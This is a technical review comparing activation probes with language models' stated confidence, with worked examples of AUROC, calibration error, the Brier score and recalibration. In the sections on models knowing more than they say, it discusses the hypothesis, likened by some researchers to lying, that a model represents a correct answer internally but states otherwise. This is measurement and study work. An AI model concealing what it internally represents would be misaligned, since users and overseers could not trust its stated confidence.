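# Discrimination and Calibration in Comparisons of Activation Probes with Verbal Confidence

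## Two ways to read a language model's uncertainty

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It answers questions by repeatedly picking from these probabilities. Some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so researchers have looked for other signals that separate the two. They can examine the numbers the model computes while it processes the question and answer, or they can ask the model how confident it is. Many studies since 2022 have compared these signals and have not all found the same one to be better.

 

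An example helps distinguish the signals. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked an Anthropic model, "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" The correct answer is Idaho.

### Hidden states and probes

The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the lists, and each layer updates the list at every token position using the lists at that position and the ones before it. The list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 hidden states.

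Position matters because a hidden state can reflect only the text up to that point. The hidden state at the end of the rodeo question can reflect the whole question but not the answer, while the one at the line break after "Idaho" can reflect both.

A probe is a small classifier that takes one hidden state and returns a probability that the answer is correct. To make one, researchers put some thousands of questions to the model, keep its answers, and label each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. For each answer they record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position. Then they fit

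p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight, and the sigmoid converts w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is −1.5 for the answer "Idaho", the probe returns about 0.18. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that make the labels most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label. Fitting does not change the language model.

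Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this method with 3,000 trivia questions and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They split the questions into five parts and, for each part, tested a probe fitted to the other four. Testing on held-out questions is essential because a classifier with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data. When Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, randomly shuffled their true and false labels, their classifier still reached 62.5% accuracy on the shuffled training data.

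### Stated confidence and token probability

Verbal confidence requires no access to the model's internals. In one version of their prompt, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues show the model the question and its earlier answer and ask for an integer from 0 to 100. Another version offers ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), and they convert each label to the midpoint of its range, so "Highly likely" counts as 0.85.

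A third format lets the model answer or pass. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave several models four-option questions, then repeated them with a fifth option to decline. A pass carries less information than a number. It suggests that confidence fell below some cut-off, which an observer also has to infer unless the prompt fixes it. Llama 3.1 70B passed on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Its low rate could reflect high confidence or a low cut-off for answering.

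Token probability differs from both the probe's output and the stated number. When the model produces "Idaho", it has already computed a probability for that token, which anyone with access to the output probabilities can read. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explained that this probability applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim itself. "Idaho", "It was Idaho" and "The state of Idaho" make the same claim, but the probability is divided among them. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and how common its words are. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7b gave the sentence "The Earth is flat" nearly 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates".

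Multiple-choice questions with lettered options largely avoid this problem because each option is a single token. In that format, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' token probabilities matched their accuracy well. For open questions they used a hybrid method, in which they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of the option meaning "True". This score, P(True), is still a token probability, but it applies to the model's verdict on the answer.

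Stated confidence and token probability agree only loosely. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues combined six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and minimum, and explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's verbal confidence. Hidden states at the line break after the answer explained a further 38%. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a weak average association between stated confidence and token probability on individual items across 30 models. A result about token probability therefore does not carry over to verbal confidence, even though papers sometimes call both "confidence".

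### Before the answer and after it

Predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly is a different problem from predicting whether an answer it has already given is correct. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor for the first problem that sees only the question, and they called its score P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were correct, the question entered the training data 20 times with a positive label and 10 times with a negative one, so the predictor learned to estimate the model's success rate. P(IK) was 18% for the rodeo question and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

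A post-answer score applies to one particular answer. A model that would name the wrong state four times out of five should get a low score before it answers, but if it happens to produce the correct answer, "Idaho", its post-answer score should be high. More information is also available after the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes on hidden states from before and after the model solved a problem, and the later probes had lower calibration error through most of the network. A study that compares a pre-answer probe with a post-answer statement, or the reverse, therefore mixes the effect of timing with the difference between probing and asking.

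Early prediction is useful because a low score at the end of the rodeo question can trigger a search for the Wikipedia article before the model writes anything. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) treats this as the main practical case for probes, but a narrow one. In its tests, confidence computed from the model's output detected errors at least as well as probes did in every model above 410 million parameters.

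### The claim that models know more than they say

Most of the comparisons bear on the claim that a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is correct, and that some of this information does not reach its stated confidence. Researchers often put this in human terms, as models knowing more about their errors than they say. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a "readout failure", and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) refers to the same idea in its title.

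If the claim holds, it affects what we can call self-knowledge in a model. Lin and colleagues defined an honest model as one that can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally. By that standard, a model with a large gap between its internal signal and its stated confidence falls short, even if it has no tendency to deceive. Someone deciding whether to trust "Idaho", or a higher-stakes medical answer, would also do better to rely on the internal signal than on the model's stated confidence.

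A successful probe shows that a model "knows" something only in the sense that a simple function can extract the information from its activations. It does not show that the model uses the information. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could decode correctness at token positions where altering the hidden state had no effect on the confidence Gemma reported. In the answer-or-pass experiments of Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would pass on, even when token probability was taken into account. It separated correct from incorrect answers less well than token probability did.

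The history of the claim starts with a comparison in which the probe did worse than stated confidence. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem was paired with GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. They also fitted a linear probe to embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a text, from a related GPT-3 model. On multiplication and division problems, the mean squared error was 12.7 for the stated confidence and 14.0 for the probe (in percentage terms, where lower is better). On questions with several right answers, it was 29.0 and 31.2. They still took the probe's performance as tentative evidence that GPT-3 had relevant features before the fine-tuning and that the fine-tuning taught it to express them.

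Kadavath and colleagues showed later in 2022 that a model could learn to predict its own success from the question alone. Their P(IK) was not a probe in the sense used here, because they retrained the entire model along with the new output. They also recognized that the score might only reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check, they took two models with different training data and compared their scores on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it alone got right than on those only the other got right, which is weak evidence that P(IK) reflects knowledge specific to the model.

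Azaria and Mitchell made the strong form of the claim. They wrote and collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network (not a linear probe) on hidden states from five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When prompted to judge the same sentences after seeing three or five solved examples, OPT-6.7b was right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the sentences came from tables of facts, so the experiment was more about the truth of other people's statements than about the model's own mistakes.

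### Ranking, numerical accuracy and an uneven contest

In a second test, Azaria and Mitchell used 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself. Their best classifier labeled 64% of them correctly when a score above 0.5 counted as "true". They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, about 0.88, and the classifier labeled 71% of the rest correctly. The scores separated true sentences from false ones better than the accuracy at 0.5 suggested.

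Discrimination and calibration are separate properties. A confidence measure discriminates well if it gives correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that answers given a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time.

A probe can match verbal confidence on discrimination and beat it on calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and a forecasting model's stated probabilities ranked forecasts almost equally well. AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one, was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were too high. Forecasts the model gave a probability of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated probabilities,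 compared with 0.044 for the probe.

In that comparison, the probe had the advantage of learning from labeled outcomes, which has nothing to do with what the model knows. A probe that ignores the hidden state shows how much this alone can do. In the experiments of Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, Gemma answered 77.4% of its trivia questions correctly. If every weight in w is set to zero, fitting b gives about 1.23, and the probe returns 0.774 for every answer. On new questions of the same kind, this probe would be almost perfectly calibrated, while Gemma's own confidence labels were off by 0.12 on average. But it could not tell right answers from wrong ones, which Gemma's labels did with an AUROC of 0.71.

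Labels help with ranking too, since they determine which direction in the hidden state the probe reads. In Azaria and Mitchell's topic experiments, the classifier was trained on roughly 4,600 to 5,500 labeled sentences, depending on the held-out topic, while the prompted model was given three or five. An ordinary model asked how sure it is about Idaho gets no labeled examples, and nobody has fitted its stated confidence to a list of its own right and wrong answers.

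## What AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score each measure

AUROC measures only how a score ranks answers, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how well the probabilities match the true rates. The Brier score depends on both. A probe can therefore beat verbal confidence on one metric and lose on another with the same answers and scores.

To compare the three measures by hand, suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them correct. It states a confidence of 0.95 for five of the correct answers and one wrong answer, and 0.80 for the remaining correct answer and the other three wrong ones.

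### AUROC

To compute AUROC, pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. A pair counts 1 if the correct answer has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average over all pairs:

AUROC = (pairs where the correct answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs).

Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 correct-incorrect pairs. In 15 pairs, the correct answer has 0.95 and the incorrect one 0.80, and each of these pairs counts as 1. Eight pairs are tied (five at 0.95, three at 0.80), and each counts as half. In the remaining pair, the correct answer has 0.80 and the incorrect one 0.95, which counts as 0. AUROC is therefore (15 + 4)/24, or 0.79.

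The name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from an equivalent calculation. Suppose only answers at or above a threshold are accepted. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the threshold is lowered. In the example, only one threshold separates the answers. Accepting those at 0.95 lets in 5/6 of the correct answers and 1/4 of the incorrect ones. The area under the straight lines from (0, 0) to (1/4, 5/6) to (1, 1) is 0.79. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on models of where species live, explains that tied scores produce these sloping segments and that the area under them equals the pair count.

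Ties matter here because almost all of them occur in verbal confidence. A probe returns a number with many decimal places, so two answers rarely get the same score, whereas a model often states the same confidence for many answers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B classify the sentences in a standard sentiment dataset. The model used eight different confidence values, and more than half of its statements were exactly 95%.

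The formula therefore needs to include the half credit for ties. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a correct answer's score is strictly higher than an incorrect one's. That definition gives the ten answers an AUROC of 15/24, or 0.625, and gives a constant score an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5. Counting ties as full wins would give the ten answers 0.958. Half credit treats a tie as a coin toss, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes it. Under this convention, the loss from coarse scores can be small. Merdjanovska and colleagues broke most of Qwen's ties by averaging over the probabilities of the digits it could have written. Mean AUROC over four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

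AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling. If g is strictly increasing, then g(s) > g(t) exactly when s > t, and g(s) = g(t) exactly when s = t, so every pair keeps its value. If the model's stated confidences in the example had been 0.30 and 0.02, its AUROC would still have been 0.79. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives this invariance as one reason for the metric's popularity. Because of it, AUROC can be used to compare scores on different scales, such as a stated percentage and a token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that ECE, by contrast, treats a score as a probability of being correct, which a token probability need not be.

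Because of this invariance, a linear probe's AUROC depends only on the direction of w, and does not change when b changes or w is multiplied by a positive number. AUROC is therefore a fairly clean measure of whether the researchers found a direction in the hidden states that separates correct from incorrect answers.

AUROC doesn't show why a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a score that tracked each question's difficulty but didn't depend on the answer reached an AUROC of 0.83. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a second model judge how uncertain each response sounded. Some of the smallest models did well on AUROC under this method. Their responses often broke the format instructions, and the judge rated such responses as very uncertain.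 Many of those responses were also wrong.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, sort the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten or fifteen bins of equal width. If bin b holds n_b of the n answers, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where acc_b is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf_b is their average confidence. In the example, six answers have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 5/6, a gap of 0.117. Four have confidence 0.80 and accuracy 1/4, a gap of 0.55. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.117 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.29.

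Suppose the model's verbal confidence had been 0.6 for every answer. All ten answers fall into one bin with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0. All 24 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, as it would be for the probe with all its weights set to zero.

Real confidence scores can drift toward a constant. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had changed how often it stated each of a few common values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Measured by ECE alone, this would have looked like a gain in self-knowledge.

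ECE also depends on both the score and the test set. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with a constant score that has no calibration error on one dataset and a large one on another. If the model that always outputs 0.6 is tested on harder questions and gets 30% right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.3, while its AUROC stays at 0.5.

### The Brier score and its three parts

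The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

Each of the five correct answers at 0.95 contributes 0.0025 to the Brier score, and the wrong one contributes 0.9025. At 0.80, the one correct answer contributes 0.04 and each of the three wrong ones contributes 0.64. The average over all ten answers is 0.2875. Assigning a confidence of 0.6 to every answer gives 0.24, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

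The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. If an answer has probability q of being correct, stating p gives an expected squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. ECE lacks this property. Suppose the answers given 0.95 confidence have a 5/6 chance of being correct and those given 0.80 have a 1/4 chance. Stating those true chances gives an ECE of 0, but so does stating 0.6, the overall accuracy, for every answer.

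In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that correspond to calibration and separation. Group the answers by stated value. In group k the model states f_k for n_k answers, and a share a_k of them is correct. The average squared error inside the group is

(f_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k).

The term (f_k − a_k)² is the error from stating the wrong number. The term a_k(1 − a_k) is the variance of the outcomes, which remains however well the model chooses its number for the group. Averaged over all groups, this variance equals the variance of the whole set, a(1 − a), minus the spread of the group accuracies around the base rate a. The result is the Murphy decomposition:

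Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(f_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Despite its name, reliability is an error, so lower is better. For the ten answers it is 0.6 × 0.117² + 0.4 × 0.55² = 0.129. Resolution is 0.6 × (5/6 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (1/4 − 0.6)² = 0.082, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Before rounding, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the Brier score of 0.2875.

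The last row of the table replaces 0.95 with 5/6 (about 0.83) and 0.80 with 0.25, the observed accuracy of each group.

| Confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Reliability | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As stated: 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2875 | 0.129 | 0.082 |
| Constant: 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Remapped: 0.83 and 0.25 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.082 |

The constant scores better than the stated confidence on calibration error and the Brier score, even though it can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Remapping the stated confidence reduces its calibration error to zero without changing how it ranks the answers. The mapping is fitted and evaluated on the same ten answers, which is fine for an illustration but would not be valid in an experiment.

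A forecaster who always states the base rate has a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore uses that term as a benchmark and calls a forecast useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability. The stated confidence in the example fails this test despite an AUROC of 0.79.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so Brier scores from different sets of answers are hard to compare. With 90% of answers correct, the constant forecast scores 0.09, far better than the remapped confidence in the table. A lower Brier score for a probe on one model than for verbal confidence on another may reflect only the difference in the two models' accuracy.

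Resolution and AUROC both measure how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but resolution ignores the direction of the separation. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a score that is 0 for every correct answer and 1 for every incorrect one. This score has the maximum possible resolution, because the answers at each value are either all correct or all incorrect, but its AUROC is 0 and its reliability term is 1.

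Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied the decomposition to 842 questions that they put to small Qwen2.5 models. About 28% of the answers were correct. Verbal confidence, which they collected as one of five labels, converted to probabilities and calibrated, had an ECE of 0.033, and a probe had 0.034. Resolution was 0.032 for verbal confidence and 0.052 for the probe, which gave the probe the better Brier score, 0.152 against 0.171. Verbal confidence had kept its ECE low by staying close to the base rate. (The probe was an unusual one. It read the hidden state before the answer, and its training labels recorded whether ten sampled answers agreed with one another, not whether they were correct.)

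### Bins and sample size

The choice of bins can change ECE enough to affect a comparison. On the same 842 questions, verbal confidence and the probe were nearly tied with ten bins, with ECEs of 0.033 and 0.034. With fifteen bins and the same scores, verbal confidence had a clear lead, with an ECE of 0.037 against the probe's 0.050.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a bin runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and holds equal numbers of answers with confidence 0.62 and 0.78. If 78% of the answers at 0.62 and 62% of those at 0.78 are correct, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. The bin then adds nothing to the measured calibration error, even though the answers with higher confidence are correct less often.

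Narrow bins can push ECE above zero even when a score is perfectly calibrated, because each bin holds few answers. If a bin holds 20 answers, each with a 70% chance of being correct, the number correct will differ from the expected 14 by 1.6 on average, which adds a gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy. With 200 answers in the bin, the average gap is about 0.026. ECE takes absolute values, so gaps in different bins can't cancel. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier many times, with 200 images and 15 bins, and ECE was usually substantially above zero. They found that this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for comparing two well-calibrated scores.

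The bias in ECE can differ between probes and verbal confidence. For a calibrated score that fills its bins evenly, the spurious ECE grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins used. Verbal confidence that is always 90 or 95 uses one or two bins, while a probe may use all ten. If both are equally well calibrated and evaluated on the same number of answers, the probe will tend to have the higher ECE.

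*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a bound on the total bias in estimating calibration error and finds that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test answers. Eight times as many answers therefore justify twice as many bins and only halve the bound. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers over bins of equal width. That works for a probe, but it is awkward when a model's verbal confidence is 95% on more than half the answers, because ten equal bins would have to separate answers with identical scores.

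Bins also affect the Murphy decomposition, which is exact only when all the scores in a group are the same. Verbal confidence can often be grouped this way. A probe's outputs are nearly all different, so grouping them by exact value would leave one answer in each group and make the reliability term equal to the whole Brier score. Researchers therefore put probe outputs in bins. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) showed that binning adds two terms, one for the spread of the scores inside each bin and one for how those scores vary with the outcomes. In its 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the usual three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the Brier score when there were few bins. With ten bins the discrepancy can be minor, as in the data of Ghosh and colleagues, where the three terms for verbal confidence add up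 to 0.1724 and the Brier score is 0.1713.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Replacing 0.95 with 0.83 and 0.80 with 0.25 is a simple case of recalibration. In general, researchers fit a function from raw score to probability on answers with known outcomes, then apply it to new answers.

Platt scaling fits a sigmoid with two parameters,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·s + B)),

where s is the raw score. As long as A is negative, a higher raw score gives a higher probability, and AUROC does not change at all.

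Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error, without assuming any other shape. For example, five answers in order of rising score might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The fitted values start out equal to these outcomes. They decrease from the second answer to the third, so the method pools those two answers and gives both their average, 0.5. The fitted values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never decrease.

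The second and third answers, which had different scores, now share one. On these five answers the tie raises AUROC from 5/6 to 5.5/6, because the pair was in the wrong order and a tie earns half credit. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) proves that isotonic regression never lowers AUROC on the data used to fit it and brings the calibration error there to zero. This guarantee does not extend to new answers. If the pair was reversed by chance, the tie discards a real difference. Five answers are also far too few to justify probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide for the software library scikit-learn, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better once there are around 1,000 examples. The guide suggests Platt scaling, with its sigmoid, to keep the ranking intact.

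Neither method can separate answers that have the same score. In the ten-answer example, five correct answers and one wrong answer have a stated confidence of 0.95, and any function of the stated confidence gives all six the same value. No mapping can therefore bring the Brier score below 0.158. An increasing function also can't correct a pair in which the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. Recalibration removes the reliability term and leaves resolution unchanged, or slightly lower if it merges groups.

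A fairer comparison between a probe and verbal confidence would recalibrate both on the same labeled answers, then test them on new ones. If both reliability terms are then near zero, any remaining difference in Brier score reflects a difference in resolution. If the probe's advantage disappears, it came from better calibration, which verbal confidence could also have gained from labeled answers.

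The labels used to fit a mapping from scores to probabilities should be separate from those used to test it. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) estimates calibration on held-out data for this reason. The answers used to train a probe should be kept out of both sets, because the probe's scores separate correct from incorrect answers better in its training data than in new data. A mapping fitted to the training answers would push probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

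### Why a fitted probe starts out calibrated

A probe gets much of this correction from its ordinary training. The quantity that fitting minimizes is called the log loss. At the minimum, a small change in b can't reduce the loss, and for a sigmoid that condition is

Σ (p_i − y_i) = 0.

The probe's average output on its training data thus equals the share of correct answers. Ordinary prompting imposes no such condition on stated confidence.

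Calibration requires more than a correct average. The log loss and the squared loss are both proper, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability, as the Brier score does. So if a probe's outputs are miscalibrated, some remapping of them would lower its loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) adds the converse, so a score is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping can lower its expected loss. Training a linear probe already searches over one family of remappings, because multiplying w and b by a constant rescales w·h + b, and changing b shifts it. Platt scaling makes the same adjustments, so applying it to w·h + b on the probe's own training data would change nothing, provided the probe was fitted without a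 penalty on large weights.

The guarantee is partial. Błasiok and colleagues construct a case with two equally common classes and a single input x, which is uniform between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other. The correct probability is 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 0 or 1 outside that range. A sigmoid can't match these jumps, so even the best-fitting logistic regression gives wrong probabilities for most values of x. A sigmoid may or may not suit real hidden states.

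Overfitting is probably the bigger danger. A probe's calibration on new answers depends on its loss on those answers, which can be well above its training loss. Błasiok and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why some earlier image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets perfectly, were badly calibrated.

The choice of training loss also affects calibration. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) trained the probe in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* with a class-balanced loss, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal total weight however many there are of each. With this loss, a probe that ignores its input returns 0.5 even when 77% of the answers are correct. This had little effect on their results because they evaluated the probe's ranking and not its probabilities, but it would distort a comparison on ECE.

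One should expect a probe trained with an ordinary loss to have low ECE when the test questions are like the training questions. Testing whether the hidden states hold information that the stated confidence lacks requires AUROC or resolution.

### Ranking answers and acting on a probability

AUROC is suited to choosing which answers to check, because only the order of the confidences matters. Suppose someone has time to check four of the ten answers. They should check the four with the lowest confidence, 0.80, which include three of the four errors. The same four answers have the lowest confidence after remapping. With a constant confidence of 0.6, they would have to choose at random and would find 1.6 errors on average.

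Suppose instead that they can check as many answers as they like, with a loss of 1 for each check and 4 for each uncaught error. Checking lowers the expected loss when the chance of an error is above 1/4, so they should check every answer with confidence below 0.75. The stated confidence is never that low, so they check nothing, and the four errors give a total loss of 16. With the constant 0.6, they check everything, for a total loss of 10. With the remapped confidence, they check four answers and miss one error, for a total loss of 8. The Brier score ranks the three in the same order as these losses. AUROC doesn't, because it is the same for the stated and remapped confidence. ECE doesn't either, because it is the same for the remapped confidence and the constant.

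The Brier score is therefore the better summary when a decision depends on the probability itself, ideally with its reliability and resolution reported separately. ECE is a useful addition because it describes how far the probabilities are from observed accuracy, but it is a poor basis for choosing between a probe and verbal confidence.

Eusebi and colleagues used the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) to evaluate confidence scores for systems that decline to answer when confidence is low. They sorted the answers from most to least confident, computed the error rate for the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and averaged these rates. Like AUROC, AURC uses only the order of the confidence scores. It also depends on the model's accuracy, because a model that makes few errors will have a low error rate under almost any ordering.

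An average over all thresholds can hide how few thresholds exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that when they rejected the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's classifications, the rest were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, they had to use the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%. They also examined the curve of accuracy against the share rejected. Published work often draws this curve with straight lines between the available thresholds. Scored that way, agreement among four sampled answers was the best of five confidence measures, but it came last when they counted only thresholds a user could set. Confidence from token probabilities, which vary continuously as a probe's outputs do, scored the same under both methods.

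## Direct comparisons of probes and verbal confidence on the same answers

When researchers score a probe and a model's stated confidence on the same answers, the probe usually has the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Its advantage in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, measured by AUROC, is less consistent, and in some studies it has none. A probe can therefore outperform stated confidence on ECE but not on AUROC in the same study.

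### The first comparisons

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with token probabilities rather than with stated confidence. They tested two open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three datasets: yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions cut down to one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true-or-false assertions (CREAK). They queried a model by taking the answer to which it gave the higher probability, and probed it by taking the answer that a linear probe on the final layer rated more likely to be correct. They fitted the probe on each dataset's training questions.

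The probe was more accurate than querying in all six comparisons. It led by about one percentage point on BoolQ. On SciQ it led by 2.7 points for GPT-2 XL and 4.5 for GPT-J. On CREAK it led by 12.4 and 20.6 points, but querying did little better than guessing there, with 51.1% and 50.4% correct.

Azaria and Mitchell, among others, had likened such gaps between a model's internal representations and its output to lying. If a model represented the right answer internally but gave a wrong one, there should be many questions on which the probe is right with high confidence and the token probabilities are wrong with high confidence. Liu and colleagues found few of these on BoolQ and SciQ. They found more on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, at least one of the two had low confidence. Often the token probabilities strongly favored a wrong answer while the probe's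 output was close to 50%. The researchers concluded that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. For GPT-J, the probe's probabilities matched its accuracy well on all three datasets, while the token probabilities did so reasonably well only on SciQ.

They also tested how much of the probe's performance came from training on labels, by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs and querying the new model. Querying the fine-tuned model beat probing the original by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 points on BoolQ. A trained probe's win over an untrained query is therefore weak evidence about what the outputs could express. The result doesn't show that the original outputs already held the information, because fine-tuning changes the whole model. A weighted average of probe and query answered 90.5% of GPT-J's SciQ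 questions correctly, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone, so the token probabilities must have carried some information that the linear probe missed.

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, added stated confidence to the comparison. They tested eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, four of which had extra training in following instructions. In the first test, the models judged statements built from Wikipedia facts, half of which the researchers had made false by swapping in another name ("Victor Hugo was born in China"). In the second, each method predicted from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The probe was a three-layer neural network rather than a linear probe. The researchers trained it on 54,000 labeled statements for the first test and about 11,000 questions for the second.

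The metric was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) against recall (the share of all correct answers that are accepted) as answers are accepted from the highest score down. Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, but its chance level is the base rate, which was 0.5 for the statements and between 0.11 and 0.27 for the questions, depending on the model.

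On the statements, the probe had the highest AUPRC. Every other method scored at least 0.1 lower in every model, except that stated confidence was competitive in one instruction-tuned Mistral model. On the questions, the probe clearly outperformed the other methods, which were close to or below chance in all but one model. The study did not measure calibration, so it reports no ECE.

The result partly reflects how well the models follow instructions. Stated confidence did better in every instruction-tuned model than in its untuned counterpart, and asking an untuned model for a confidence level partly tests whether it can respond to such a request. The researchers expected stated confidence to catch up as models got better at following instructions. They also acknowledged that training gave the probe a clear advantage over methods that involved no training. When they tested the statement probes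 on facts from a second dataset, AUPRC fell by 0.15 to 0.31, to between 0.59 and 0.81.

### Equal ranking with unequal calibration

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports nearly equal AUROCs, 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated probabilities, which fits that expectation. Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast, answered 302 questions about news events ten times each, usually with several news articles in the prompt. One question was where a court would hold the first hearing in a terrorism case. The prompt was much more detailed than "How confident are you?" It requested a probability between 0 and 1, said that a Brier-type rule would determine the model's reward, and included a worked example.

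The probe was also more elaborate than a linear function of one hidden state. It applied a linear layer to a summary of how the values in the hidden states varied together across the prompt and the reasoning.

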